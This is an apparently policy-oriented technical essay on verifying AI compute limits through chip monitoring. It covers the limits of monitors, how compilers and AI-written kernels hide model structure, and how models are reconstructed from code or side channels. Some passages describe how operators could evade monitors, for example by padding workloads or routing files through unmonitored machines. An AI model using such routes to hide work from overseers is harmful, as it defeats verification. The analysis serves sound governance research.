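The developer can also put generation on separate chips, which would load new weights from time to time and otherwise do the same work as chips that serve a chatbot. This affects an idea in the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues note that training with 2025 algorithms needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could require connections slow enough that only inference is practical. Slow connections would hamper the chips that compute gradients but barely affect the ones that generate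 answers. The example model is 800 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, and a link of 25 gigabits a second could deliver a new copy in a little over four minutes. The draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning, so the operations on both sets of chips presumably count toward the total.

Sometimes a forward pass counts as training only because of something that happens later. Suppose a model writes a million mathematics problems in March. The chip performs the same operations whatever the developer later does with the problems. If the developer keeps them private and trains a new model on them in June, the European Commission counts the March operations towards the new model's total. Those operations need not count if the developer has made the problems public, or if the problems turn out to be useless and the developer abandons the experiment.

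### Which model is it?

A model in memory is a long string of numbers, so a verifier can compare its hash with the hash of a known model. If they match, the chip holds an exact copy. But a large model needs several chips. The example model's 800 gigabytes would fill ten H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. Each chip can hash only its own part, so the verifier has to know how the operator divided the model.

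A mismatch is much less informative, because the hash changes if a single weight does. Converting a model from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers changes nearly all its bytes, though most people would still call it the same model. Conversely, fine-tuning that only adds a small set of extra weights leaves the hash of the original weights unchanged, but the model may behave quite differently.

Laws tend to define a model by its history instead. According to another law firm's summary, Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, the EU generally treats a modified model as a new one if the modification took more than a third of the original's training compute. For the example model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so a company could use 10^24 operations to change every weight and the EU would generally still treat the result as the old model. In California,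 the developer would add those 10^24 operations to the original model's total. Under the draft treaty, the modification would be ten times over the limit if the original model predated the treaty.

All these answers depend on the number of operations that went into the change, and comparing the old and new weights doesn't give that number. A model registry could record it, and *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, includes one among its possible verification mechanisms, along with "model fingerprint attestation". A chip could use a registry to look up a model it recognised, but it couldn't reconstruct an entry that nobody had made.

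### Facts about the world

A model that counts lorries in satellite images does the same arithmetic for a haulage company as for an army. The images might contain clues about who is using the model, such as tanks, but a news agency also has reasons to look for tanks. Other terms are even harder to read off a chip. SB 53 has a separate category for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which a regulator would check in the company's accounts. The draft treaty allows exemptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and these exemptions depend on what people do with a model after training it.

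People who write rules often deal with this by substituting something easier to measure. Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. So their treaty would treat anyone who exceeds its computation limits without permission as trying to build a superintelligence. The AI Act's presumption is a milder version of this approach. Both rules use the amount of computation as a substitute for what a model can do, which makes them easier to check but means they will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

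The substitution works better for training than for use. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research on superintelligence. Harack and colleagues similarly think that five years of serious effort could make rules about computation in data centres verifiable, but that rules about AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify, partly because weapons move around and armies keep them secret.

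### The indistinguishability argument

A general argument underlies many of these cases. It applies to any interpreter, such as a circuit on the chip or a person reading a log, that has to decide whether a workload breaks a rule.

1. The interpreter's verdict depends only on what it observes at its own level. Identical observations lead to identical verdicts.
2. Two workloads can produce identical observations at that level.
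3. The rule permits one of them and forbids the other.
4. Therefore the interpreter gives the wrong verdict on at least one of them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any real disagreement has to be about whether such a pair of workloads exists. That depends on what data the interpreter has. The 65-day training run and the chatbot are such a pair if it has only operation counts, but not if it can also compare the weights over time. The mathematics problems from March are a much harder case, because a perfect record of everything the chip did that month would be the same whether or not the operations ended up counting under the rule.

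Real measurements are never identical, because timing and power draw vary from run to run, so the argument has to be made with probabilities. Let δ be the largest difference between the two workloads in the probability of any event the interpreter could observe. If the interpreter decides whether to raise an alarm from its observations alone, the probability of an alarm differs by at most δ between the workloads. The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm under the permitted workload, and the miss rate is the probability of no alarm under the forbidden one, so the two rates must add up to at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1, they add up to at least 90 per cent, which is little better than the 100 per cent that guessing would give.

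Noise therefore helps only to the extent that it differs between the two workloads. Classifiers can often separate ordinary training from ordinary inference, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against workloads designed to evade them. An operator who wants to hide training will try to make δ small, for example by adding delays or useless arithmetic.

Watching for longer can make up for a small δ. With n independent observations, the lower bound on the sum of the two error rates falls to 1 − nδ. If δ is 0.001, the interpreter needs at least 500 observations before that sum could be less than a half. The operator also has to keep up the resemblance for 65 days instead of a few microseconds, which may be expensive. But if δ is exactly zero, watching for longer doesn't help. With the mathematics problems, the interpreter would have to keep watching until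 June, possibly on a different chip.

That suggests monitoring more chips. A monitor on all 16,000 could do the addition itself, and might also detect the chips exchanging gradients, which chips running a chatbot don't need to do. I think this works for the simplest cases, provided the monitor covers every chip involved.

 

The draft treaty deals with coverage by requiring every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

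A more thorough remedy is to add records of origin, in which a trusted component notes which model produced each file and which later job read it. A verifier could then follow the mathematics problems from March to June. The two workloads would produce different observations, so the second premise would be false. But the records would have to survive every copy, because an operator who moved the file through one unmonitored computer could present it in June as new data from somewhere else.

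A rule can also change what the operator may do. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could limit connection speeds, operations per second or number formats, so that permitted inference no longer resembles banned training. If they still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off. The interpreter would then err only by stopping people from using the chips legitimately, not by allowing banned training.

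### What Rice's theorem adds

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning the outputs it gives for its inputs, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that no monitor can recognise training.

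For example, no checker can always tell from a program's code whether the program will return different weights from the ones it received. Given any program P, one could write a new program that runs P and, if P finishes, changes the weights and returns them. The new program returns different weights exactly when P finishes, so a checker that could always detect this could also determine, for every program, whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

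So nobody can build a tool that reads arbitrary code in advance and always correctly tells whether it will train a model. This matters for a verifier who hopes to approve an operator's software just by inspecting it. But the theorem is about programs with unlimited memory and time, and a real job has a fixed amount of both. In principle, a verifier could run the job and look at the result, although this might take as much computation as the job itself.

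The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". A verifier could accept only programs in a restricted form that is easy to analyse, and reject the rest. The theorem does not apply to a monitor that observes a program as it runs, because the monitor only has to detect what has already happened.

Rice's theorem and the indistinguishability argument describe different obstacles. In Rice's theorem, the checker has the complete program but still can't always work out what the program will do. In the indistinguishability argument, the interpreter lacks the information to tell a haulage company's lorry count from an army's, and even unlimited computing power wouldn't supply it.

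## How do compilers and hand-written kernels hide a model's structure?

Many of the methods engineers use to speed up AI models also remove clues to the model's structure. Deep-learning compilers such as XLA, which turn a computation graph into kernels, do much of this optimisation. PyTorch's compiler, TorchInductor, generates many of its kernels in Triton, a language in which people write code for whole tiles of data and Triton's compiler handles the individual threads.

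Nobody designed compilers or hand-written kernels to conceal anything, so in ordinary use they widen only the weak semantic gap. But an operator who wants to hide something can use the same tools and has a good excuse for doing so.

### What a compiler changes

Suppose the example layer from the first section adds a constant to each output and then sets negative numbers to zero. An unoptimised program runs three kernels, writing the 64-megabyte output to the chip's main memory and reading it back between them. Fusion merges the three into one kernel, which gives the same result and writes it to main memory once. The intermediate results and the boundaries between the operations disappear, but the inputs and the final output are still in memory.

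Compilers don't fuse everything. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (Chu and Li, 2026) explains that TorchInductor passes matrix products to libraries such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS and fuses the smaller operations around them, such as normalisations. In a model compiled this way, the largest operations usually still run as separate kernels that a monitor could count.

Tiling cuts a matrix product into pieces that fit in the small, fast memory next to each processing unit. The size of the pieces depends heavily on the chip, so it reveals little about the model. A kernel may also pad a matrix to fill the last tile. *ForgeMegakernel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that pads the number of requests it processes together to 8 or 16, so nine requests cause as much arithmetic as sixteen. The number of tiles still gives a rough idea of the matrix's size.

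Because (AB)C = A(BC), a program can also multiply a chain of matrices in a different order. One benchmark in Zhang, Wu and colleagues' *Omokage* (2026) multiplies four matrices as (AB)(CD), which takes 1.416 trillion operations. Of the five possible orders, A(B(CD)) takes the fewest operations, 1.381 trillion, and its intermediate matrices have different shapes from those in the source code. In any order, though, the program must have a product's inputs before it can compute that product.

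A change of precision can be more confusing. Recent chips multiply 16-bit numbers much faster than 32-bit ones, so a kernel can split each 32-bit number into several 16-bit parts, multiply the parts and add up the results. The BF16x9 mode of cuBLAS replaces one 32-bit product with nine 16-bit ones. If our example layer used 32-bit numbers, its 5.5 × 10^11 operations would become about 5 × 10^12, all in a format that doesn't appear in the model's code. The inputs and outputs would stay in 32-bit format. Such splitting matters less for large training runs, which mostly use 16-bit or smaller numbers already.

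A compiler may also change a matrix's layout, which is the order of its numbers in memory. It may store the weights row by row, column by column or tile by tile, whichever the kernel reads fastest. The values stay the same, but a hash of the memory will no longer match the published model's hash. A verifier could still compare the values in a way that ignores order, such as counting how often each one occurs.

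For common operations, the library often has several kernels and may not select one until the program runs. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, studied image-recognition networks, whose main operation is the convolution. NVIDIA's library had seven ways to compute a convolution, and a single one could turn into more than ten kernels. Using only running times and memory traffic, Hu and colleagues misidentified about 30 per cent of kernels. They did better when they also considered which layers usually follow each other, because the choice of kernel doesn't change the order of the layers.

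Large models also have to be split across chips. Eight chips could each hold an 8192 by 1024 slice of our weight matrix, so no chip would perform a matrix product with the layer's full width. But each chip produces only 8 megabytes of the output, and if the next operation needs all 64 megabytes, the chips have to exchange their outputs. A monitor on the connections between chips could calculate the full width from that traffic.

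### Attention with and without fusion

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on information from other tokens. It runs in several parallel heads, and each head starts from three matrices called the queries Q, the keys K and the values V. Each has N rows, one per token, and d columns. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, give the standard formulas:

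S = QKᵀ/√d

P = softmax(S), applied to each row

O = PV

The score matrix S has an entry for every pair of tokens. With 4096 tokens, a width of 128 and 16-bit numbers, it takes up 4096 × 4096 × 2 bytes, or 32 MiB (a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes). Q, K, V and the output O take up only 1 MiB each. If three separate kernels do the work, and we ignore the chip's caches, the traffic to and from main memory is:

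| Kernel | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Q and K, 2 MiB | S, 32 MiB |
| Softmax | S, 32 MiB | P, 32 MiB |
| Output | P and V, 33 MiB | O, 1 MiB |

The total is 132 MiB, of which 128 MiB is the scores or the proportions computed from them, which cross the memory bus four times. This traffic is a strong sign of attention to someone watching the bus. It also reveals the number of tokens, N, because the size of the block of scores grows with the square of N.

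*FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a fused kernel that never writes the scores to main memory. The difficulty is that softmax divides each entry by a sum over the whole row, so it seems to need the complete row at once. FlashAttention instead works through the keys and values in blocks. For each row it keeps the largest score so far (m), the sum so far (l) and an unfinished output (o). When a block arrives with scores s_j and values v_j, the kernel updates all three:

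m′ = max(m, max_j s_j)

l′ = e^(m − m′) l + Σ_j e^(s_j − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) o + Σ_j e^(s_j − m′) v_j

For example, if the largest score so far was 3 and the largest in the new block is 5, the kernel multiplies the old sum and output by e^(−2), about 0.135, and then adds the new terms. After the last block, it divides the output o by the sum l, which gives the same result as ordinary attention apart from rounding.

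With tiles of 128 by 128, the score matrix in our example becomes 1,024 tiles, which exist only briefly on the chip. Main-memory traffic can fall to 4 MiB, with 1 MiB for each input and 1 MiB for the output. This approach made attention 7.6 times faster on GPT-2, an early language model. The two matrix products still take about 8.6 × 10^9 operations.

Fusion also weakens a clue that a program is training a model. The backward pass needs P again, so an unfused program would have to store 32 MiB per head until then. A fused kernel recomputes the scores instead. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) save one 32-bit number per row for this purpose, the inverse of the softmax sum, which takes 16 KiB for our head.

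However, the recomputation increases the number of multiplications. The backward pass of attention takes four matrix products, each as large as either of the two in the forward pass, and recomputing the scores adds a fifth. A monitor that could count tile multiplications might look for this five-to-two ratio of backward to forward work.

Each generation of chips has needed a new version. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips multiply matrices about twice as fast as the previous generation, Hopper, but the B200, a Blackwell chip, computes exponentials no faster, and softmax needs one for every score. Zadouri and colleagues' kernel therefore computes some exponentials on the ordinary arithmetic units, using a polynomial approximation, and skips unnecessary rescaling. It reached 1,613 trillion operations a second, 71 per cent of the chip's maximum. A monitor that recognised softmax by counting uses of the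 exponential unit would miss the exponentials computed on the arithmetic units.

Six months later, Stashuk and colleagues replaced the running maximum with a fixed number in some cases, which removes the rescaling step. The change gave an average speedup of 7.3 per cent. Even one generation of chips can need more than one kernel. *MpFA* (2026) notes that kernels written for consumer Blackwell chips can't make full use of the data-centre version, which has an extra kind of on-chip memory.

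### A whole model in one launch

A megakernel is the most extreme form of fusion, running a complete forward pass, or many of them, in one launch. Li and colleagues report that ordinary software launches between 280 and 448 kernels on an H100 for each token it generates. In the 280-launch case, 158 were small kernels for jobs such as normalisation. An observer could learn a lot from that sequence of launches, including roughly how many layers the model has, because the pattern repeats, but a megakernel replaces the whole sequence with a single launch.

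Engineers wrote the first megakernels for language models by hand, one model at a time. *MPK* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a compiler that produces them from PyTorch code. The compiler divides each tensor operation into tasks small enough for one processing unit and adds a scheduler that runs on the chip as part of the kernel. The scheduler also admits new requests and removes finished ones, which is normally the host computer's job, so a new question from a user needn't cause a new kernel launch.

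The model's structure moves from the launches into data. MPK keeps a 352-byte description of each task in the chip's memory, including its inputs, outputs and settings. In the megakernels of Li and colleagues, an interpreter inside the kernel reads a list of instructions for each processing unit. A monitor built to parse the format could extract more information from such a list than from ordinary launches. This would be like a hypervisor reading process descriptors, except that whoever writes the megakernel can invent the format.

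Megakernels change memory traffic less than they change the number of kernel launches. Li and colleagues found that their megakernels read the same number of bytes per token as conventional software, because generating a token still requires reading the weights. For an 8-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format, that means reading about 16 gigabytes per step, however many kernels are used. Writes fell from 7.7 to 1.4 megabytes per token for one small model, because the intermediate results stayed on the chip.

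The main exception is the key-value cache, which has to reach main memory. It holds the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Li and colleagues used the cache to check their kernels layer by layer, and a monitor with access to it could probably count the layers in the same way.

It is less clear how widely operators will use megakernels. Cheng and colleagues reported that MPK ran at 1.0 to 1.7 times the speed of the leading conventional systems. But when Li and colleagues tested MPK on five configurations against a newer release of one of those systems, SGLang, it ran at 0.47 to 0.91 times SGLang's speed. Their own 14 megakernels, for models of up to 13 billion parameters, were on average 1.21 times as fast as SGLang. AI agents running Claude Opus 5 wrote these megakernels, with about 48 rounds of editing and testing for each.

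*AutoMegaKernel* (2026) also uses an agent to turn whole models into single kernels. It checks each schedule before running it, so a bad schedule produces an error message instead of freezing the chip. All of these systems are for inference, and some chips are poorly suited to them. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) points out that Apple's public software has no way to make all parts of a running kernel wait for each other.

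### Kernels that only one company has

A monitor's builders can study NVIDIA's libraries in advance, though many of the kernels come without source code. They can't do that with kernels that an AI company writes and never publishes.

Such kernels are common. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports over 8,000 Triton kernels at the company, in addition to its older code. Meta's advertising systems use more than 1,500 models on NVIDIA and AMD chips and on Meta's own accelerator, MTIA. An expert needed two to eight weeks to write a kernel for one kind of chip, and a new generation of chips made the work obsolete every 12 to 18 months. AI agents now write many of these kernels in hours, and Meta uses them in production.

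Other companies do the same for language models. Google DeepMind (2025) used its coding agent AlphaEvolve to speed up an important matrix kernel in Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut the model's training time by 1 per cent. Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* describes kernels generated for one model, Qwen 3.5 122B, that ran 1.8 to 5.2 times faster than the best general-purpose kernels in vLLM, a popular inference system.

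A kernel specialised for one model can be easier to interpret than a general-purpose kernel. The general-purpose kernel takes the model's dimensions as arguments, while the specialised one may have them built into its code, so anyone who can read that code learns more about the model. But a monitor that only recognises known kernels has nothing to compare the specialised one with.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well AI models do this by having 28 of them rewrite the same 30 scientific computing programs for an NVIDIA B300. For each program, the researchers calculated the highest speed the chip should allow with the original algorithm and number format. Gemini 4 Neon's working solutions averaged 2.0 times that limit, and Claude Opus 5.5's averaged 1.6 times. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3, reached 0.32 times. The 840 attempts cost $7,128 in total, or about $8.50 each.

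To beat the limit, the AI models had to change something the researchers had assumed was fixed. In 66 solutions they used narrower number formats without being told to, and still passed the accuracy tests. In 19 they changed the algorithm. One program simulates 239 time steps, and eight solutions replaced them all with a single calculation whose running time doesn't grow with the number of steps. This wouldn't work on a transformer's layers, because it requires every step to be linear and a transformer has non-linear functions between its matrix products. Even so, counting the operations in these solutions would reveal little about the original program.

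The test's settings didn't allow Blackwell's newest matrix instructions, so in 26 solutions the AI models wrote programs that compiled their own kernels with different settings while running. The machine code for those kernels wasn't in the program file, so a verifier who had approved the file beforehand would have missed it.

AI models can now also write kernels without the libraries. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an agent to write attention kernels for Hopper and Blackwell that contain no NVIDIA library code. On average, the kernels were 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 and 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4. People sent the agent 162 messages, typically a sentence or two long, and wrote none of the code. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues won a first, a second and a third prize at a contest in May 2026 with kernels that contained no human-written code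 (*SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*).

*When AI Starts Writing Systems Code*, a talk at the machine-learning conference MLSys, warned that very few AI-generated kernels are reliable enough for production without a lot of human supervision. Zhang and colleagues rejected 28 solutions that had passed their tests but had bugs that appeared with other inputs. In *KernelShift* (2026), which used Arm processors rather than accelerators, the best agent's kernels reached only 0.70 times the speed of the vendor's own tuned kernels.

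For a verifier, though, the cost of writing a kernel matters more than whether it sets a speed record. When a custom kernel took an expert several weeks, most operators had a strong reason to use the standard ones. Now an operator who wants unfamiliar kernels can have them written for a few dollars each, and they only need to be fast enough to be practical.

### Why a table of kernel names goes out of date

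A simple monitor might look up each kernel's name in a table of meanings. This would work only if each name had one meaning and the names stayed the same.

One library kernel serves many models, and many places within each model. Chu and Li describe a matrix kernel that runs in all 12 layers of a transformer and appears in the records under the same name each time. In a typical name, such as `cutlass_80_simt_sgemm_128x32_tn`, an expert can read "sgemm" as a 32-bit matrix product and "128x32" as the tile size, but nothing refers to a model or a layer. The naming conventions are also partly undocumented. *VortexSynth* (2026), which reconstructs workloads from measurements, accepts a property from a kernel's name only if the launch dimensions agree with it.

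One model can also produce many sequences of kernels. MPK prepares a separate task graph for each combination of GPU type and batch size (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). It would need 15 graphs to serve one model on three generations of NVIDIA chips with up to 16 requests at a time. Other vendors have their own libraries, so the same matrix product might run as a cuBLAS kernel on an NVIDIA chip and a muBLAS kernel on one from the Chinese company Moore Threads. *KernelGenBench* (2026) lists several such equivalents and divides matrix multiplication in cuBLAS alone into 14 variants by number format and other details.

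The table would also need constant updates. A table that covered every attention kernel in use at the start of 2026 would have needed new entries for FlashAttention-4 in March, the kernel by Stashuk and colleagues in the autumn, and the ones by Oliaro and colleagues in November. Those are only the published kernels, and TorchInductor also generates names as it compiles, such as `triton_poi_fused_relu_addmm_0`.

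A better approach is to make a new table for each build of the software. Chu and Li's tool combines the compiler's own record of what it fused with two kinds of measurements from running the program. On compiled workloads such as GPT-2, it matched 95 to 100 per cent of the kernels' running time to named PyTorch operations. On an older kind of network that runs inside a closed NVIDIA library, it left over 85 per cent of that time unmatched. The tool also depends on records that the operator controls, so a verifier would need a way to check them.

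### What optimisation preserves

Engineers have spent years removing anything that slows a model down and doesn't affect its result. Removing what remains in the fastest kernels would therefore probably slow the model down or change its result, so those remaining parts are good candidates for the dependable features that the crash test was meant to find.

Compilers and hand-written kernels preserve a model's inputs and outputs best, because a kernel that changed them much would be useless, but they preserve them only approximately. Li and colleagues compared their megakernels and SGLang with a much more precise calculation, and the megakernels' errors were 0.38 to 0.72 times as large as SGLang's. Both were accurate enough to use. A verifier who repeats a calculation with a different kernel should therefore expect small differences even when the operator is honest.

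Most of the arithmetic survives as well. The exceptions can raise or lower the count:

- Recomputation adds operations, such as the fifth product in the backward pass of attention.
- Splitting numbers into narrower formats can multiply the count, by nine in the case of BF16x9.
- Sparsity lets a kernel skip work. In most language models a token can't use later tokens, so nearly half the score matrix has no effect. Of the 1,024 tiles in our example, a kernel can skip 496.
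- A different algorithm can change the total completely, as with the 239 time steps.

Data dependencies survive because a calculation can't start without its inputs. MPK makes a task wait for another only when it needs numbers the other produces, which removes many unnecessary waits but keeps all the necessary ones. Recomputation makes the dependencies harder to follow, since a later step may use a fresh copy of a result instead of the original. In a megakernel, many dependencies are also visible only inside the chip.

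Traffic between chips is easier to observe from outside. MPK sends each piece of a result as soon as it is ready, and it does this inside the megakernel, so a monitor has no separate communication kernel to detect. The data still has to cross the connections between chips, but an operator can reduce the amount by sending numbers in a narrower format or by having each chip recompute a result instead of receiving it. The amount of traffic also depends on how the operator divides the model among the chips.

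## Can a model be reconstructed from the kernels that ran?

Optimisation leaves most of a model's arithmetic and data dependencies in place, so it might be possible to work backwards from them to the model. Security researchers have tried this for several years, usually to learn how much of a company's model an attacker could steal from a phone or a shared server. A verifier would need many of the same techniques.

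An analyst could try to reconstruct a model from the compiled code, which they can take apart and run as often as necessary, or from a record of the code's execution, such as memory traffic or counter readings. The code contains far more information, sometimes including the weights, but an operator may refuse to hand it over. A monitor on or near the chip would normally have only the record.

### Decompiling a neural network

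An ordinary decompiler turns machine code into something like C. For a neural network, that would mean pages of nested loops, and the reader would still have to work out that a particular set of loops was, say, a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights (a filter) over an image. Decompilers for neural networks try to recover the computation graph and the weights instead. An early one was BTD, which Liu and colleagues built in 2022 for programs that run on ordinary x86 processors. It works in four steps:

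1. Recognise the operations. Compilers usually turn each tensor operation, or each fused group of them, into one function. BTD passes the names of the function's instructions to a small neural network, which predicts the operations inside. It first splits the names into recurring parts, so that `mulps` and `vmulps`, two versions of the same multiplication, look alike.
2. Rebuild the graph. BTD runs the program once and records where in memory each function reads its inputs and writes its outputs. If one function reads from the place where another wrote, BTD connects them. A meaningless image will do as the input, because these networks perform the same operations whatever the image shows.
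3. Work out the dimensions. BTD traces one output number back through the instructions to get a formula for it in terms of memory addresses. Suppose the formula uses four inputs, at 0, 4, 12 and 16 bytes from some starting point. Each number takes up four bytes, so the inputs form two pairs of neighbours and the filter is 2 by 2. The second pair begins 12 bytes after the first, so each row of the image has three numbers.
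4. Copy out the weights. The addresses in the formula also lead to the region of memory that holds the weights.

Some settings have to be calculated. A convolution has a stride S, which is how far the filter moves at each step, and padding P, which is the number of rows of zeros added at each edge of the image. If the image has height I, the filter has height K and the output has height O, then

O = ⌊(I + 2P − K)/S⌋ + 1

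where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Say the decompiler has found that I is 224, K is 7 and O is 112. A stride of 1 would need negative padding. A stride of 2 works, but only with padding of 3. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, a newer decompiler, simply try small values in ascending order until a pair fits.

The fourth step also requires the memory layout, because compilers rearrange weights for speed. By default, the weights for one output channel of a convolution sit together. TVM may instead store corresponding weights from several channels side by side, so that the processor can load them with one instruction. BTD recovered the order for 33 of the 34 convolutions that TVM had rearranged this way. In the remaining one, it got about 73,000 weights wrong, out of nearly 12 million in the network, and the rebuilt network no longer behaved like the original.

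### How well does it work?

Liu and colleagues tested BTD on 65 programs, mostly image-recognition networks, which they had compiled with eight versions of TVM, Glow and NNFusion. BTD recovered 59 of them correctly, and an experienced user could quickly fix three of the others. To test correctness, they recompiled most of the recovered models and checked that these gave the same answers as the originals, apart from rounding.

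BTD recognises operations less accurately than it first appeared to. Li, Meng and colleagues found that about 58 per cent of its training data for TVM, and 18 per cent for Glow, also appeared in its test data. When they removed the overlap and retrained BTD, its average accuracy at this step was between 55 and 80 per cent, depending on the compiler version and settings. BTD still recovered the models after they corrected its errors in recognising operations.

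NeuroDeX uses a general-purpose language model to identify operations. An ordinary decompiler first turns each function into C-like code, then GPT-4o reads the code and chooses from a list of candidate operations. For programs compiled with TVM, NeuroDeX uses the dimensions in the code to shorten that list beforehand. On 96 programs, compiled from 12 networks for x86 and Arm processors, it identified 99.2 per cent of operations in the programs compiled with TVM and 97.6 per cent in those compiled with Glow. It was also faster than BTD.

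Operations are harder to identify when several are fused into one function. BTD sometimes misclassified a convolution fused with an addition as one that also set negative numbers to zero, because that combination was so common in its training data. Liu and colleagues could correct this error automatically, since setting negative numbers to zero requires a maximum in the formula.

For a fused function, NeuroDeX starts with the convolution or matrix product, then examines the function's other inputs. If one comes from an earlier function, it must be a shortcut that adds that function's output. Otherwise, NeuroDeX follows the input through the instructions until it reaches a multiplication or an addition. GPT-4o then checks whether the function ends with a non-linear step. On TVM's fully optimised programs, NeuroDeX identified between 89 and 100 per cent of each network's operations.

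Some of GPT-4o's mistakes were simple arithmetic errors. An operation that averages a 7 by 7 window multiplies by 1/49, so a reader can work out the window's size from the number 0.020408 in the code. GPT-4o read 0.00591716, which is 1/169, as a 17 by 17 window instead of 13 by 13. A current language model would probably get that right.

A change of number format is harder to undo. In eight of the programs, the compiler had converted the weights to integers and mixed some of the scaling factors with ordinary multiplications. Li, Meng and colleagues estimated the missing factors by running the programs on 5,000 images and training the recovered models to match. The rebuilt models chose the same label as the originals 72 per cent of the time on average and 26 per cent in the worst case. Large language models often run in 8-bit or narrower formats, so a verifier would often face this problem.

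### How much of this carries over to GPUs?

Both decompilers read code for ordinary processors. In 2022, Liu and colleagues thought it would be extremely difficult to decompile GPU code without the manufacturers' help. NVIDIA supplied a disassembler, which lists a kernel's instructions, but revealed only part of what the instructions mean. But TVM's output for GPUs included a separate library with detailed information about the model, so an analyst might not need to decompile the kernels. Liu and colleagues considered x86 programs harder in that respect, because everything is in one compiled file. An operator who wanted to keep the model secret would presumably not hand over the separate library.

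The tools for observing GPU code have improved since then. *WarpGuard* (2026) traces the execution path through a program's CPU and GPU code using NVBit, an NVIDIA research tool that inserts extra instructions into compiled kernels. In its full mode, the overhead ranged from 15.5 times for one image network to 120 times for another. A lighter mode that traces whole functions reduced this to between 1.9 and 6.9 times. WarpGuard checks that a known program ran as expected, which is easier than working out what an unknown program does, but a GPU decompiler could use similar traces.

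The first step might be the easiest to transfer. Tile multiplications are distinctive instructions, and language models that can write good kernels for NVIDIA's newest chips can probably also read them. To recover dimensions, the decompiler would often need a kernel's launch arguments as well as its code.

Matching addresses should also work between ordinary kernels, because one kernel writes its result to main memory and the next reads it from there. It would fail inside a megakernel that keeps results on the chip, so the decompiler would have to find the boundaries between operations within a single program and follow the data through on-chip memory. If the model is split across chips, someone also has to combine the decompiler's findings from each chip.

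Li, Meng and colleagues also left out transformers. They tested only image models, and they explain that compilers break attention into several smaller operations, which makes the graph much more complicated. Language models also tend to keep their weights in separate files, so the program alone wouldn't contain them.

Many large language models also use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative blocks of weights. One meaningless input might leave most of the blocks unused, and the decompiler would miss them. It could run more inputs, but it would need a way to detect when every block had been used.

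### Reconstruction from a record of the run

Without the code, a researcher has to infer each operation from its effects. Hu and colleagues' 2019 system for image-recognition networks, later called DeepSniffer, did this with a method from speech recognition. Speech-recognition software turns a noisy sequence of sounds into words, based partly on which words usually follow each other. DeepSniffer turned a noisy sequence of kernels into layers in a similar way, then estimated the layers' dimensions and connections. *InferNet* (2023) tried to infer architectures from GPU profiles that summarise a run.

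Methods like these don't recover the weights of large models. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for researchers who design processors, concluded that no existing side channel could do this reliably at the scale of billions of weights. A side channel is any indirect evidence of what a computer is doing, such as its timing or memory traffic. For instance, reading the 67 million weights in the first section's example layer moves 128 megabytes whatever their values, so counting bytes reveals the size of the matrix but not its contents.

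A rule based on computation may require only the model's size, though, because the number of parameters is one of the two quantities in the 6ND estimate. Of these projects, *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, ASPLOS 2026) is the closest to what a verifier would want. It checks the size of transformers, using NVIDIA's Nsight Compute profiler to read performance counters for every kernel.

Counters give a fairly direct measure of a model's size. In a GPT-2-style transformer with width d, each layer uses three d by d matrices to produce the queries, keys and values for attention. In a 16-bit format these matrices take up 6d² bytes, and the chip has to load all of them to generate a token. If the counters show that one layer loads 6.3 million bytes for these matrices, then d is about 1,024.

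The number of operations is a second clue. With a batch of four requests, the step takes 2 × 4 × 3d² operations, or about 25 million. Each weight is used in two operations per request, so the batch size is half the number of operations per weight.

A whole layer of this design has about 12d² weights, with 4d² in attention and 8d² in the feed-forward part, which expands each token to a width of 4d and shrinks it again. If the same pattern of kernels appears 24 times per token, the model has about 300 million weights, not counting those that represent its vocabulary. Other designs need other formulas. Many Llama models, for instance, have smaller matrices for keys and values than for queries, so the verifier first has to know or guess the type of transformer.

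Wave can check a claim about a model's size without identifying its exact architecture. Suppose a cloud company claims that its model has at least 10 billion parameters. Wave searches for a model below that size that would fit the counter readings. If there is none, the claim stands. For a claimed maximum, it searches for a larger model that fits. The project's published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, tests this with claims set at 0.75 and 1.25 times the model's real size. The tests of claimed minimums cover several sizes of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models, on two consumer GPUs and the H100.

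*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that Wave is 87 to 93 per cent accurate, using 24 counters per kernel. The paper describes Wave's task as distinguishing families of inference workloads, but the tests in the code concern claims about size. The accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how often Wave would catch a false claim.

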